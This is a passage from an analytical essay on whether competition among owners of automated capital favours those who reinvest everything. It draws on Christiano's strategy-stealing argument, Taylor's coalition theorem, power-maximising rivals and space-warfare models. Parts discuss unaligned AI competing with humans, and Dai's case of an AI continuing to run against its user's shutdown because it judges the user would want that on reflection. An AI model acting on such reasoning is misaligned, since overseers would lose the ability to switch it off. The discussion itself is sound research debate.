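Patient families have long existed, but none has come to own all the world's capital, the outcome Becker's theorem predicts. Trammell and Patel think this is because extra machines were worth little without extra workers. When the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose, and capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. If robots can do the work, they remain useful as their number grows, so the rich can keep accumulating capital without lowering its return and raising wages in this way.

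They first imagine a fully automated economy in which everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same fraction of income, earns the same return and suffers no shocks to their wealth. Income inequality would then settle at a high level. They suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person gets everything. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If people save at different rates or earn different returns, inequality keeps rising.

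Trammell and Patel expect owners to differ both in how much they save and in the returns they earn. The rich have historically saved more than the poor, and from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Private companies, which ordinary investors can rarely buy into, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell and Patel expect the eventual winners to be those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Having many children does not help, because each child inherits less.

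Starting wealth is the least secure of these advantages. The share formula implies that a head start only delays being overtaken by a faster-growing rival. The advantage lasts if larger fortunes also earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel expect this, but better financial services for small savers might prevent it.

In *Dos Capital*, one of many replies to the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that its conclusion follows from its premises but finds several of them unstated and implausible, including that humans will remain the main owners of capital, stay in control of their decisions, and keep their property even when it amounts to whole galaxies. The argument from rivalry assumes obedient AI, which addresses much of the concern about control but not the concern about property, since a government with obedient AI could still confiscate a fortune. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution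 if democratic control survives.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that capital can grow without limit only if its return, after depreciation, always exceeds the 3% to 5% a year that savers demand for waiting. Scarce land could push the return below that level. Rapid progress could too, because it makes last year's machines obsolete and investors need compensation for the loss. Capital's share of income might then rise to 60% or 70% and stop.

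Falling returns on capital are a good objection to the claim that labour's share will fall to zero, but a weaker objection to the claim that selection favours owners who reinvest more. In Becker's model, the return falls to what the most patient saver demands, and that saver ends up with all the capital. Falling returns do slow this process. If the return is 1% instead of 10%, expanders who reinvest everything while others reinvest four fifths need 2,300 years to go from 1% to half of total wealth.

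In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell has since questioned the premise of full automation, observing that some goods require humans by their nature. Putting on a concert, for example, partly means employing human performers. Spending on concerts would keep some income flowing to people. But money that owners reinvest isn't spent on concerts, so the more wealth expanders hold, the less this helps.

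### Two senses of being outcompeted

Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. Its rivals may gradually acquire the resources it started with, until it has none left and dies out. Or it may survive indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking, while its share of the population and of total wealth steadily declines.

Becker's less patient household loses everything it owned, though nobody steals from it. In the share formula, the slower owners' share of total wealth shrinks, but they are 96 million times richer than at the start by the time the expanders overtake them. Selection can therefore run its full course without making any owner poorer, as long as the slower owners reinvest enough for their wealth to grow.

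Bostrom regards a declining share as a disaster too. He is concerned about what he calls eudaemonic agents, beings that keep consciousness and do some things for their own sake, such as play, art and friendship. Rivals that pursue only growth would use up space, sunlight and matter that these agents could have put to better purposes. Even perfectly secure property would not prevent this, because the fastest growers would be the first to claim unowned resources in space. He also doubts that property would remain secure. The growing majority could seize the eudaemonic agents' property by force, or press governments for laws in its favour.

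How much the lost opportunity matters depends on what people want resources for. If expanders take 99% of the galaxy and use it only to grow, someone who wants a long and comfortable retirement may lose nothing, but someone who hopes to see the galaxy full of happy lives loses almost everything.

### Satisfied owners, heirs and luck

The most likely weakness in the premise is that differences in reinvestment may not last, because owners may decide that they have enough. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind argued that people usually want wealth for comfort and then admiration, not for its own sake, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Trammell replied that a person who never tires of capital will save more than others and so eventually hold most of the wealth. He thought such people already exist, and that not all of them are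 greedy. Some want political or religious influence, and some utilitarians would like to pay for as many happy lives as possible. Imas had no answer to the suggestion that a few exceptions might be enough.

In the past, death has usually undone the work of exceptional savers. Their children squandered the money, or their foundations spent it. The share formula can take this into account. Let m be the fraction of expanders' wealth that passes each year to people who reinvest no more than everyone else. If m is smaller than the growth gap, the expanders' share settles at

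1 − m/(a − b)

and if m is larger, their share shrinks towards zero. Suppose that a fortune falls to such heirs once every 30 years on average, so that m is 3.3%. With growth of 10% against 8%, the expanders lose ground. With 100% against 80%, they end up with about 83% of all wealth. Ordinary family life may thus be enough to prevent concentration at today's rates of growth, and far from enough in an economy ten times as fast.

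Dividing an estate among heirs does not by itself slow its growth. If ten heirs all reinvest as their parent did, their combined wealth grows at the same rate. Companies, trusts and foundations can last indefinitely. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel note that this hardly matters if those assets earn many times more. They also suggest that AI could make it easier for owners to commit their successors to a plan. An obedient AI that serves the founder's trust may protect the fortune for centuries, but one that serves the heirs will help them spend it.

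Expanders can become spenders, but spenders can also become expanders, and these new expanders then start to outgrow the spenders. Bostrom points out that a population can keep its values only if it gains at least as many members from rival values as it loses to them.

Luck obscures small differences in growth rates for a long time. Suppose that chance alone typically changes the ratio of two owners' wealth by 15% a year. These changes partly cancel out, so their effect grows only with the square root of time, while a difference in growth rates adds up steadily. A 2-point advantage in annual growth takes about 56 years to match the typical effect of luck, while a 20-point advantage takes about seven months, or somewhat longer if a faster economy is also more volatile. Luck matters less to expanders as a group, because some have good years while others have bad ones.

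Expanders can also lose their wealth by risking too much of it. If a repeated bet doubles the stake with a probability of 60% and otherwise loses it, an owner who stakes everything each time has the highest expected wealth but is almost certain to go broke. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth, the owner would stake 20% of their wealth each time, which makes it grow by about 2% per bet. Trammell and Patel expect the investors who eventually remain to be those who stay close to this rule, so the most reckless expanders would not last.

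Two historical cases count against the idea that today's rich will stay on top. Beren (2024) recounts in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that landed aristocracies owned almost all the capital in most pre-industrial societies, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years of the Industrial Revolution because they had the wrong kind of capital. Patel offers a similar explanation for why the Rockefellers' descendants do not own everything. A small part of the economy of a century ago produced most of the later growth, and before index funds existed, an heir could not easily buy a share of the whole economy. Neither case counts against selection, since the landowners lost their position to people whose assets grew faster.

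### Growth by other means than copying

Selection favors owners who expand their productive capacity faster, whatever they invest in. It favors a large digital workforce only when another worker is the best investment available. That is very likely early on, since few power stations or mines could match the profit on the first copies. Once copying has lowered the value of a worker's output to the cost of running the worker, an owner who keeps adding workers loses money on each one and falls behind a rival who buys land or pays for research.

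Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for about 5% of world income today, but think the share could approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually cover the planet. The fastest-growing owners might then be landlords who employ few digital workers themselves. The digital population would still be enormous if their highest-paying tenants used the land and energy to run digital workers, but much smaller if simple machinery could earn more from the same sunlight.

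## Whether owners who spend on humans can keep pace

A pension fund that pays its members now falls behind a conglomerate that buys chips. The fund could instead delay the payments, buy the same chips, grow at the same rate, and pay its members far more later. If this works in general, principals who care about humans can imitate expanders, and the third premise of the argument from rivalry is false.

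### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano first examined this idea for a different contest, between humans and AI that does not obey them. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) supposes that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. Humans can expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future if, for every strategy the AI could use, a group of humans of similar size has a strategy that gains as much flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose final use they can decide later. Christiano calls this condition the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof that the second player in certain board games cannot have a sure way to win. If the second player had one, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the same method.

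The mathematics behind Christiano's case is a theorem by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. A unit-sum game divides a fixed total of 1 among its players, and it is symmetric if players who swap places also swap their shares. Taylor proved that in a symmetric unit-sum game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows the other side's strategy.

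Suppose one of 100 players is the rival, and each of the other 99 independently chooses an action with the same probabilities as the rival. All 100 players are then in the same position, so each expects 1% of the total, and the 99 together expect 99%. Unknown facts about the world don't change this, because they affect every player in the same way. If the rival is a team of ten, the other 90 players form nine teams of ten, and each team copies the rival's method, including any coordination among its members.

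This guarantee holds only for majorities. Taylor also describes a game in which each player names a number from 1 to k, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. A majority can agree to name a number chosen at random, which an outsider has a one-in-k chance of guessing. If k is 1,000, the majority takes almost everything.

A majority may also get less than its proportional share. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, which the smaller group divides. Two players who agree to choose different colours always make a combined gain. If the other three all choose blue, four blues pay $4 to the one red, and the pair gains $3 overall. If the three split two and one, the pair still gains 50 cents. When the payoffs are rescaled to add up to 1, the three players, who are 60% of the group, get at most half of the total, which is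 exactly the share Taylor's theorem guarantees them.

Taylor also sees a practical difficulty in copying a rival's plan. A good plan for gaining resources depends on where its owner is and what that owner already has, so a copier has to extract the general method from the particular plan, and it isn't obvious how to do that.

Rivals who all command obedient AI are better placed to copy one another than the humans in Christiano's case. Several of the eleven possible failures he lists arise because it is hard to get AI to do what people want, a problem the argument from rivalry assumes is solved. The fund can rent the same AI as the conglomerate and ask it how to grow as fast. Much of the answer will be to buy whatever pays best, and the fund's dollar buys as many chips as anyone else's. By the share formula, two owners who grow at the same rate keep their shares, so copying works even for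 a small owner, and showing this doesn't require Taylor's theorem.

### Whether "later" ever comes

Suppose the fund and the conglomerate are equally rich, double their wealth every year, and would both like to spend it on people eventually. If the fund stops reinvesting first and spends its income from then on, its share of their combined wealth falls from half to less than 1% in seven years. The conglomerate would suffer the same fall if it stopped first, so each may wait for the other. If growth had no limit, they could wait forever and never spend their wealth on people.

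Once every cheap source of land and energy has an owner, another year of reinvestment adds hardly anything, so both owners can start spending on humans without falling behind. They might also agree to start at the same time. An owner that cares about how much it has, rather than its share of the total, can start whenever it likes, provided its property is secure.

People need support in the meantime, and if a fund pays nothing for 20 years, many of its members will die before they receive anything. An owner who wants today's humans to do well therefore has to spend something during the contest, and the cost depends heavily on how the owner sets the amount.

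### What human spending costs

The last failure Christiano lists is that people care about many things besides the long-run future. He imagines an AI with 1% of resources that spends everything on future influence, while humans with the other 99% spend a tenth of theirs on it. The AI then spends 1 unit and the humans 9.9, so the AI gets 1/10.9 of the influence, or about 9%.

That is a large gain, but it happens only once. Suppose instead that rival owners divide their income this way every year, in an economy where capital earns 100%. The wealth of the 1% who reinvest everything would grow at 100% a year and the others' at 10%, so the 1% would hold half of all wealth in about five years.

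To see which spending is dangerous, take an owner whose wealth W grows continuously at a rate r if the owner reinvests everything, and who spends a fixed sum c on people each year. Wealth then changes at the rate

dW/dt = rW − c

and an owner who starts with W₀ has, after t years,

W(t) = (W₀ − c/r) exp(rt) + c/r

An owner who starts with wealth W₀, grows it at rate r and spends nothing on humans has W₀ exp(rt) at time t. Compared with that owner, one who starts with the same wealth but spends c a year on humans loses a fraction of wealth that approaches c/(rW₀) over time. If W₀ is 100, c is 1 and r is 100% a year, the loss is 1%. The fraction levels off because an endowment of c/r earns c every year, so the owner can set that much aside at the start and let the rest grow at rate r.

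When wealth grows faster, spending a fixed sum reduces an owner's long-run wealth by a smaller share. With the same wealth and spending, the loss is 10% of long-run wealth if r is 10%. If r is 1%, the spending uses up the owner's entire income and the owner's wealth never grows.

An owner who spends a constant share f of income is in a different position, because wealth then grows at (1 − f)r for as long as the contest lasts. By the time an expander's wealth has doubled n times, this owner has only

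2^(−fn)

of what full reinvestment would have produced. The loss keeps compounding, and there is no level at which it stops. The table shows how much of an expander's wealth three owners would have if they all started with 100 and earned 100% a year.

| Times the expander's wealth has doubled | Spends 1 a year | Spends 1% of income | Spends 10% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 93% | 50% |
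| 33 | 99% | 80% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 0.1% |

The first two owners start out spending the same amount on humans. The first continues to pay a fixed 1, while the second pays 1% of a growing income, so the second soon spends far more and falls behind as a result.

Payments can rise without becoming ruinous if they grow more slowly than the owner's wealth. If they start at c and grow at a rate g below r, they cost a fraction c/((r − g)W₀) of the owner's long-run wealth. Pensions that started at 1 and grew by 50% a year forever would cost the owner in the example 2% of that wealth. The expense becomes prohibitive only if people's income has to keep pace with the whole economy.

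The cost is likely to be higher than 1%. People now consume most of what the economy produces, so c would start large. If c were 15 instead of 1, the owner would give up 15% of long-run wealth at a growth rate of 100%, and 75% at a rate of 20%. The amount spent on people may also have to grow, because digital workers could bid up the price of the land and energy that people need. If an owner promises each person a house and garden rather than a fixed number of dollars, g might be uncomfortably close to r.

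### Fragile people, reckless rivals and threats

Christiano lists human fragility as a separate problem. People are easy to kill, so an owner who wants them alive may have to protect them from weapons that would hardly affect a data centre. Only one side has this weakness in his original contest, but among rival owners the expander is usually human too, or employs human directors. The fund has far more people to protect, since it has a million members and the conglomerate has only a boardroom. Protection costs a fixed sum if a good shelter lasts, but a constant share of income if the defences have to grow along with the attackers' arsenals.

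An owner who plans to spend on humans in 50 years must also keep that intention until then, while rivals with highly capable AI may be trying to change the owner's mind. Avoiding outside contact would be safer, but the owner would miss useful information. Some values may be easier to argue for than others, and growth has the advantage that anyone can measure it. But the fund's AI can help its trustees recognise manipulation, and the conglomerate's directors can be persuaded too. With obedient AI on both sides, the two are much more evenly matched than a human and a hostile machine would be.

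Recklessness is harder to copy. Suppose that an untested technology would add one percentage point to its user's share of world wealth, but has a 2% chance of destroying everything. Using it would raise the expected share of an owner with 10% of the world's wealth to 10.8% (98% of 11%), but lower that of an owner with 60% to 59.8% (98% of 61%). With these figures, owners who consider only their own wealth would take the gamble if they held less than 49% of the world's wealth. An owner who cares about everybody would refuse it whatever their share, because they also count everyone else's losses.

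Competition tends to remove owners who gamble only with their own money, but not those whose gambles endanger everyone. If such a gamble fails, it destroys careful owners along with reckless ones, and if it succeeds, the reckless owners get ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that trade-offs between safety and growth could favour reckless owners, and that conscientious competitors may lower their standards to keep up.

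According to the same work, callous groups have an advantage in extortion because they can credibly threaten to destroy many human lives, which a group that represents and values those lives cannot do. This advantage grows as better technology for extortion becomes available.

A small game shows how much this could matter. A cautious owner values winning a contest at 3, a rival's victory at 2, because people would still live tolerably, and a disaster at 0. A ruthless owner values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. The cautious owner moves first and can gamble, wait or concede. Gambling has a 60% chance of victory and otherwise ends in disaster. If the cautious owner waits, the ruthless one has the same three options, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

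The ruthless owner would gamble, because 60% of 3 (1.8) is more than half of 3 (1.5). For the cautious owner, waiting is therefore worth 60% of 2, or 1.2, while gambling is worth 1.8 and conceding is worth 2. So the cautious owner concedes, and the ruthless owner wins everything without either of them taking a risk. The cautious owner could have copied the rival's strategy but had no reason to. Taylor's theorem doesn't rule out this result, since the game is not unit-sum when disaster shrinks the total.

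Bargaining may not protect the weaker side even when nobody is ruthless. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) points out that bargaining guarantees each party only what it would have if talks failed, which can be less than it had before the two met. The parties in Mohseni's model are humans and AI, but if AI remains a tool, the humans' counterpart is whoever controls it. Humans without a powerful owner on their side would then keep their former standard of living only if the controllers needed something from them, feared what they could do, or cared about them.

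### Rivals who want growth for its own sake

The owners discussed so far all want resources to do something with them. Carlsmith also considers competitors with power-maximising values, who want growth and control for their own sake. He called these values "locust-like" in a 2025 talk, then regretted the word because it makes the beings who hold them sound like pests.

Carlsmith contrasts power maximisers with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips. A utilitarian can imitate the paperclip maximiser while both are gathering resources, because they differ only in what they eventually make. Neither wants to waste resources, so they can also agree on limits. A power maximiser has no final use to save resources for, so it might burn a whole galaxy's worth to reach the next galaxy 1% sooner.

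A simple model shows why imitation then fails. Two owners each hold half a unit of energy and compete for one new unit. Each can burn part of what it has in order to expand faster, and they divide the new unit in proportion to what they burn. An owner who burns a while the rival burns b ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

If both owners want usable energy, each does best by burning 0.25 and finishes with 0.75. If they agreed to burn nothing and split the new unit equally, each would finish with 1. This is a negative-sum race, a contest that leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. Both owners therefore have a reason to seek that agreement.

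If the rival wants only to capture new territory, it burns its whole half unit, and the first owner's best reply is to burn about 0.21. The first owner then has 0.29 of its old energy and 0.29 of the new, or about 0.59 in total, while the rival gets 0.71 of the new. If the first owner also burned everything, they would split the new unit equally, but the first owner would have only 0.5 to use, less than it gets by letting the rival pull ahead. No bargain to burn less will appeal to the rival, because it doesn't regard the burning as a loss.

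This model assumes that owners who burn more energy win more. If a little energy provides nearly all the speed or security that anyone can get, a power maximiser gains almost nothing by burning more. It is also unclear how many owners would be power maximisers. But Christiano's 2013 essay *Why might the future be good?* observes that organisations that value expansion for its own sake already seem able to expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values. Carlsmith similarly expects a steady pressure towards valuing power in itself, so an owner could become a power maximiser without starting out as one. His main remedy is to stop such agents from arising or growing, though he finds the control this would require frightening.

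Ordinary moral limits can also slow an owner down. Carlsmith mentions agents who won't lie or steal, and strategies that involve suffering or exploitation. An owner who believes that digital workers can suffer may pay to make them comfortable. This expense rises with the number of workers, so it lowers the return on each one. The loss therefore compounds, as it does when an owner spends a constant share of income, but not when the owner pays a pension of fixed size.

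### Mistaken owners and slow approvals

An obedient AI may also be limited by its owner's judgement. Wei Dai, an early designer of digital currency who often writes about AI, argued in an exchange with Christiano that people make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist. An AI that defers to what its user currently wants will therefore, in Dai's view, do much worse than one that correctly understands the user's deeper goals and plans for them with superhuman skill. Rivals could also exploit the user's mistakes.

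Christiano replied that the user would ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the profits, or more generally to acquire flexible influence. He did not have in mind an AI that starts a car company because its user has heard that car companies are profitable. Dai objected that Christiano had elsewhere described AI with far narrower aims, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that the AI seemed safe because of the narrow description and competitive because of the broad one.

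Christiano answered that the narrow systems were for only one step of training. The finished AI would learn from even smarter AI, which would use everything that unaligned rivals knew to judge which resources were valuable. The finished AI would serve the preferences the user would have after careful reflection. Dai then asked what would happen if the user tried to switch the AI off and the AI believed that the user would, on reflection, want it to continue. Christiano said that ideas such as "shut down" and "remain in control" also had to be understood as the user would understand them on reflection.

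The AI described in this reply is more competitive, but also less obedient in the everyday sense. The reply answers Dai's objection best for owners willing to state a broad aim and let the AI work out the rest. That is easy for an owner who wants profit, but harder for trustees who disagree about what a good retirement is and want to judge each plan for themselves.

Human approval also takes time. Suppose each round of investment takes 30 days and the trustees need another three days to approve it. They complete ten rounds while a rival who needs no approval completes eleven, so their growth rate is about 9% lower. If both start with the same wealth, the trustees will have only an eighth as much as the rival by the time the rival's wealth has doubled 33 times. If each round took three years, a three-day delay would hardly matter. Faster growth therefore makes approval delays a greater disadvantage,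 even though it makes fixed payments to humans easier to afford.

The trustees could avoid most of the delay by approving general policies, or by reviewing past decisions while new work goes ahead. But either approach leaves more decisions to the AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how people might voluntarily hand over one function after another to more competent AI systems until they have little influence left.

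Owners may also skimp on checking whether their AI still does what they want. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a world in which humans repair AI systems after failures and can favour those that have helped people. This rewards helpful behaviour, but someone has to find out which systems have helped. If everyone shares the benefit equally, selection favours humans who leave that work to others. If those who do the work also gain something for themselves, the practice can survive, but only if enough people already take part. Lo and Zhao do not assume that the AI systems are obedient, but owners who rent the same obedient AI from one developer face a similar temptation, because each can save money by letting the others test the latest version.

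### Whether values and competition separate

Christiano's 2013 essay gives a broader reason for optimism. He argues that natural selection doesn't favour selfishness as such, because anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack, whether they hope to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. If both groups plan well, they will behave alike until it is time to spend their resources, so selection won't favour either group before then.

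Christiano gives two reasons why selection has not mainly favoured patience in the past. Animals do not reason backwards from distant goals, so evolution had to give them immediate drives to eat and breed. Parents also cannot choose their children's values. Organisations have a similar problem, because a foundation can grow only by hiring people, whose own values gradually replace the founder's. Machines that plan well and pass on their goals exactly would remove both obstacles, and selection would then mainly favour patience. Christiano expects this to turn out well because he thinks people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic.

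A reader of *Why might the future be good?* doubted that such planners would survive long enough. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. The reader replied that the planners people could build in time might be too inefficient to compete with other designs. This objection is weaker if every owner has obedient AI, because the fund and the conglomerate can use the same system as their planner.

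Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, raises a different objection, that fanatics can be patient too. His model starts with a population in which 1% care about the long-term future and share Christiano's values, 0.2% are fanatics, and the rest care only about the near term. The three groups spread at rates of 1.5, 1.8 and 1. The well-meaning planners grow to just over 20% of the population, then decline as the fanatics take over. The result depends entirely on the chosen rates, and Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently. But the model shows that patient groups can outgrow short-sighted ones without kind people ending up in charge.

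Mohseni finds that if AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, care for humans lasts only while something reliably penalises the uncaring variants, such as customers leaving them. The same reasoning would apply to owners who give money away, but not to those who reinvest everything now and give later, because until then they keep as much as anyone else.

Those owners still have to make sure that the giving eventually happens. Storing the plan is easy because the instructions take up very little memory, and computers can compare copies and correct errors far more reliably than genes can. But with each new generation of AI, an owner who wants humans to benefit has to verify that the new system will still carry out the plan, and may have to turn down a faster design that nobody can verify. A rival willing to let any successor hold power, whatever its values, can adopt the faster design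 at once.

Competition could therefore continue to shape values even among excellent planners, by favouring those who care least about what their successors want. The size of this effect depends on the cost of verification and the number of generations. Suppose that one owner has to spend 1% of income on verification and a rival spends nothing. After the rival's wealth has doubled ten times, the careful owner is only 7% behind. After a thousand doublings, the careful owner has less than a thousandth of the rival's wealth.

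## How long the contest could last

The fourth premise of the argument from rivalry is that growth continues long enough for expanders to hold most resources. A small advantage in growth becomes overwhelming after a thousand doublings, but that many doublings are physically impossible because they would multiply the original size by about 10^301. The supply of energy offers a rough test of whether growth could last long enough.

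### Doublings instead of years

Suppose that expanders' wealth grows 20% faster than everyone else's, so that it doubles six times while the others' doubles five times. This would happen if everyone earned the same return but the others reinvested only five sixths of their income. By the share formula, when the others' wealth has doubled n times, the ratio of the expanders' wealth to theirs has grown by a factor of

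2^(0.2n)

How far expanders get from a starting share of 1% depends on how many doublings are left.

Humans use about 20 trillion watts of power. Sunlight reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere at about 174,000 trillion watts, which is 8,700 times as much, or 13 doublings. The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is 19 trillion times present human use, or 44 doublings.

If wealth grows in step with energy use, the ratio of the expanders' wealth to everyone else's rises only about sixfold by the time the economy uses as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun, giving them about 6% of total wealth. If growth continues until the economy uses the Sun's whole output, the expanders become so large that their own growth uses up much of the room for growth. Total wealth doubles 44 times, the expanders' wealth about 50 times, and the others' wealth 42 times. The ratio rises by a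 factor of about 340, which gives the expanders 77% of the total.

| Expanders' starting share | Growth advantage | Share at all sunlight reaching Earth | Share at the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 17% |
| 1% | 20% | 6% | 77% |
| 1% | 50% | 42% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 39% | 96% |

Faster growth brings these shares sooner but doesn't change them. The 44 doublings take about 1,000 years if the economy grows 3% a year, or 66 years if it doubles every 18 months.

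The calculation assumes that the growth advantage never changes, that nobody switches policy, and that owners can capture all the energy. The last assumption matters least. Clouds, ice and air reflect about 30% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and crops need some of the rest, but losing half the energy removes only one doubling.

Assuming that wealth tracks energy is a more serious simplification, since better computers will do more with each watt. Restrepo's figures for computing capacity allow about 110 doublings, enough to give the expanders a share of more than 99.9%, but this probably overstates their gains. Only growth that comes from reinvesting widens the gap between owners. An improvement that every owner can use makes them all richer in the same proportion, so their shares don't change.

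On the central figures, expanders would own most of an economy that had spread around the Sun, but would remain a small minority in one confined to Earth. The premise is therefore much weaker if heavy industry stays on Earth.

### When all the energy has an owner

Once every watt of the Sun's output has an owner, an expander can grow only by buying from other owners or taking from them. The slower owners in the example would have 23% of the output, which is more than four trillion times the energy humans use now. If their property were secure and they spent only their income, they could keep that share and devote all of the income to people. Impatient owners might still sell, as the less patient household does in Becker's model.

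The contest continues if force works. Suppose an attacker has to spend k dollars to overcome each dollar of defence, and that expanders with $77 face other owners with $23. If k is 100, the other owners are safe from an all-out attack once they spend 77 cents on defence, about 3% of their wealth. If k is 10, they need to spend about a third of their wealth. If k is below about 3.3, they cannot make themselves safe even by spending everything.

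A rival who wants profit is easier to deter than one with power-maximising values. The profit-seeker will not spend more than $23 to gain $23, so if an attacker must spend k = 100 times as much as the defender to win, 23 cents of defence is enough. Whether owners can stop competing and start spending on humans therefore depends mainly on k.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers the case in which whole star systems are easy to defend. Their owners could then, in principle, preserve the starting distribution indefinitely, even if the expansion had left it very unequal. Some might trade or give systems away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

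### Attack and defence in space

In a video recorded in March 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies. Each galaxy has a single civilisation that has already invented everything useful. Millidge assumes known physics and considers three kinds of weapon.

- **Lasers** give no warning, because nothing travels faster than their light. But a gunner 2.5 million light years away sees targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes as long again to arrive. It could hit a star or a planet, but not a habitat that keeps changing course at random.
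- **Projectiles** close to the speed of light can steer as they approach. At 90% of light speed they take so long to cross the gap that a defender who sees the launch has about a quarter of a million years to respond. Because space is nearly empty, a sideways push is enough to make them miss.
- **Invasion fleets** have to brake, which makes them conspicuous for thousands of years, and they then face an opponent whose whole industry is close at hand.

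Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that a settlement phase of a few million years will fix each party's share almost permanently. He allows that some attackers might want to destroy a civilisation just for the sake of destroying it, and stresses that defenders have the advantage once they have spread out and prepared.

According to an anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, the physics contains errors but the conclusion probably still holds. One error concerns diffraction, the unavoidable spreading of a beam, and correcting it helps the defender. By the standard formula, an infrared laser with a mirror 1,000 km wide would light up a region tens of millions of kilometres across at that distance. Concentrating the beam on a spot 100 km in radius would require a mirror about as wide as Earth's orbit.

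The critique also argues that deflecting a projectile would be harder than the analysis implies, requiring about 10^20 joules for one weighing a billion kilograms. But accelerating the same projectile to 90% of light speed takes about 10^26 joules, so the attacker still uses a million times as much energy on each shot. It hardly matters, given that ratio, whether expanders are three times as rich as their rivals.

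A better objection in the critique is that the analysis assumes two equally advanced sides, which makes a stalemate likely. Rival owners might not be equally advanced, and being able to deflect projectiles with few resources doesn't help a defender that cannot detect them.

One commenter on Carlsmith's 2025 talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%. The commenter guessed that leaving power maximisers entirely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, roughly the chance that attack has the advantage. The commenter reasoned that reaching distant targets in time takes a lot of resources, so the first owner of a region can protect it with a small fraction of its resources, but conceded that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge attacks. These are one person's guesses, but I would be wary of much more confident estimates.

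Distances inside the solar system are far shorter. Light from the Sun reaches Earth in about eight minutes, so an attacker within the solar system can see roughly where a target is now. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that new military technology, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking already favour attackers in space and make conflict more likely. Goodman is writing about present-day satellites, but all 44 doublings would take place within the solar system, many of them around the Sun, which nobody can hide. Owners could therefore lose their shares by force before distance protected any of them.

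Even distance may not protect against vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about a 40% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that such a disaster becomes almost inevitable once enough independent settlements exist, unless some very widespread government prevents it. If a billion settlements each had a one-in-ten-billion chance of causing it every year, it would probably happen within a decade.

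### Hanson's race for unclaimed stars

Beyond the solar system, wealth cannot keep doubling at a steady pace, because settlers have to travel to whatever they want to own. Speed then matters more than the reinvestment rate. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what competition would favour in such a race.

His settlers send out "seeds", small craft that each try to found a colony at an "oasis" such as a star. A colony grows for a while, uses what it has gathered to launch more seeds, and the process repeats. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to the first seed that lands. The number of new colonies that a colony can expect to found, if every target is still empty, is

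G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has gathered, less the fixed cost of a launch site, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. Waiting longer raises R. Faster or tougher seeds raise C, and longer journeys raise A.

Selection at the frontier favours the combination that covers the most distance per year, counting the time spent growing between flights, while keeping G at 1 or more. In a stable race, G at the front is exactly 1. If it were 2, some colonies could pull ahead by launching a little sooner or aiming a little further and accepting fewer successors. Their descendants would become the new front. This continues until colonies have no spare growth left to trade for speed. Each frontier colony then launches a great many seeds, of which only one succeeds on average.

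Suppose one seed in a million survives and a colony has just enough resources to launch a million. If its owner keeps half of the resources for the residents, the colony can launch only 500,000 seeds and will found half a new colony on average. After 20 such generations, these lineages would have less than a millionth as many colonies at the front as they started with. The owner could maintain its number of colonies by launching later, but would then fall behind.

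Most of the resources that frontier colonies gather therefore go into craft that never arrive. Colonists who fall behind, if they keep their ancestors' values, hurry after the front and leave any resource that would take too long to exploit. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. A slower wave of settlers might use the remaining resources later, though he did not model this in detail.

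The result depends on many generations of settlement and enough variety among colonies for selection to act on. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, whereas long-range settlement might involve only a few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument by Armstrong and Sandberg that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and send probes to the stars around it. Selection would have very little effect over two generations. An owner who kept half of each generation's resources for people would found a quarter as many colonies as one who kept nothing, compared with about a millionth as many after twenty generations.

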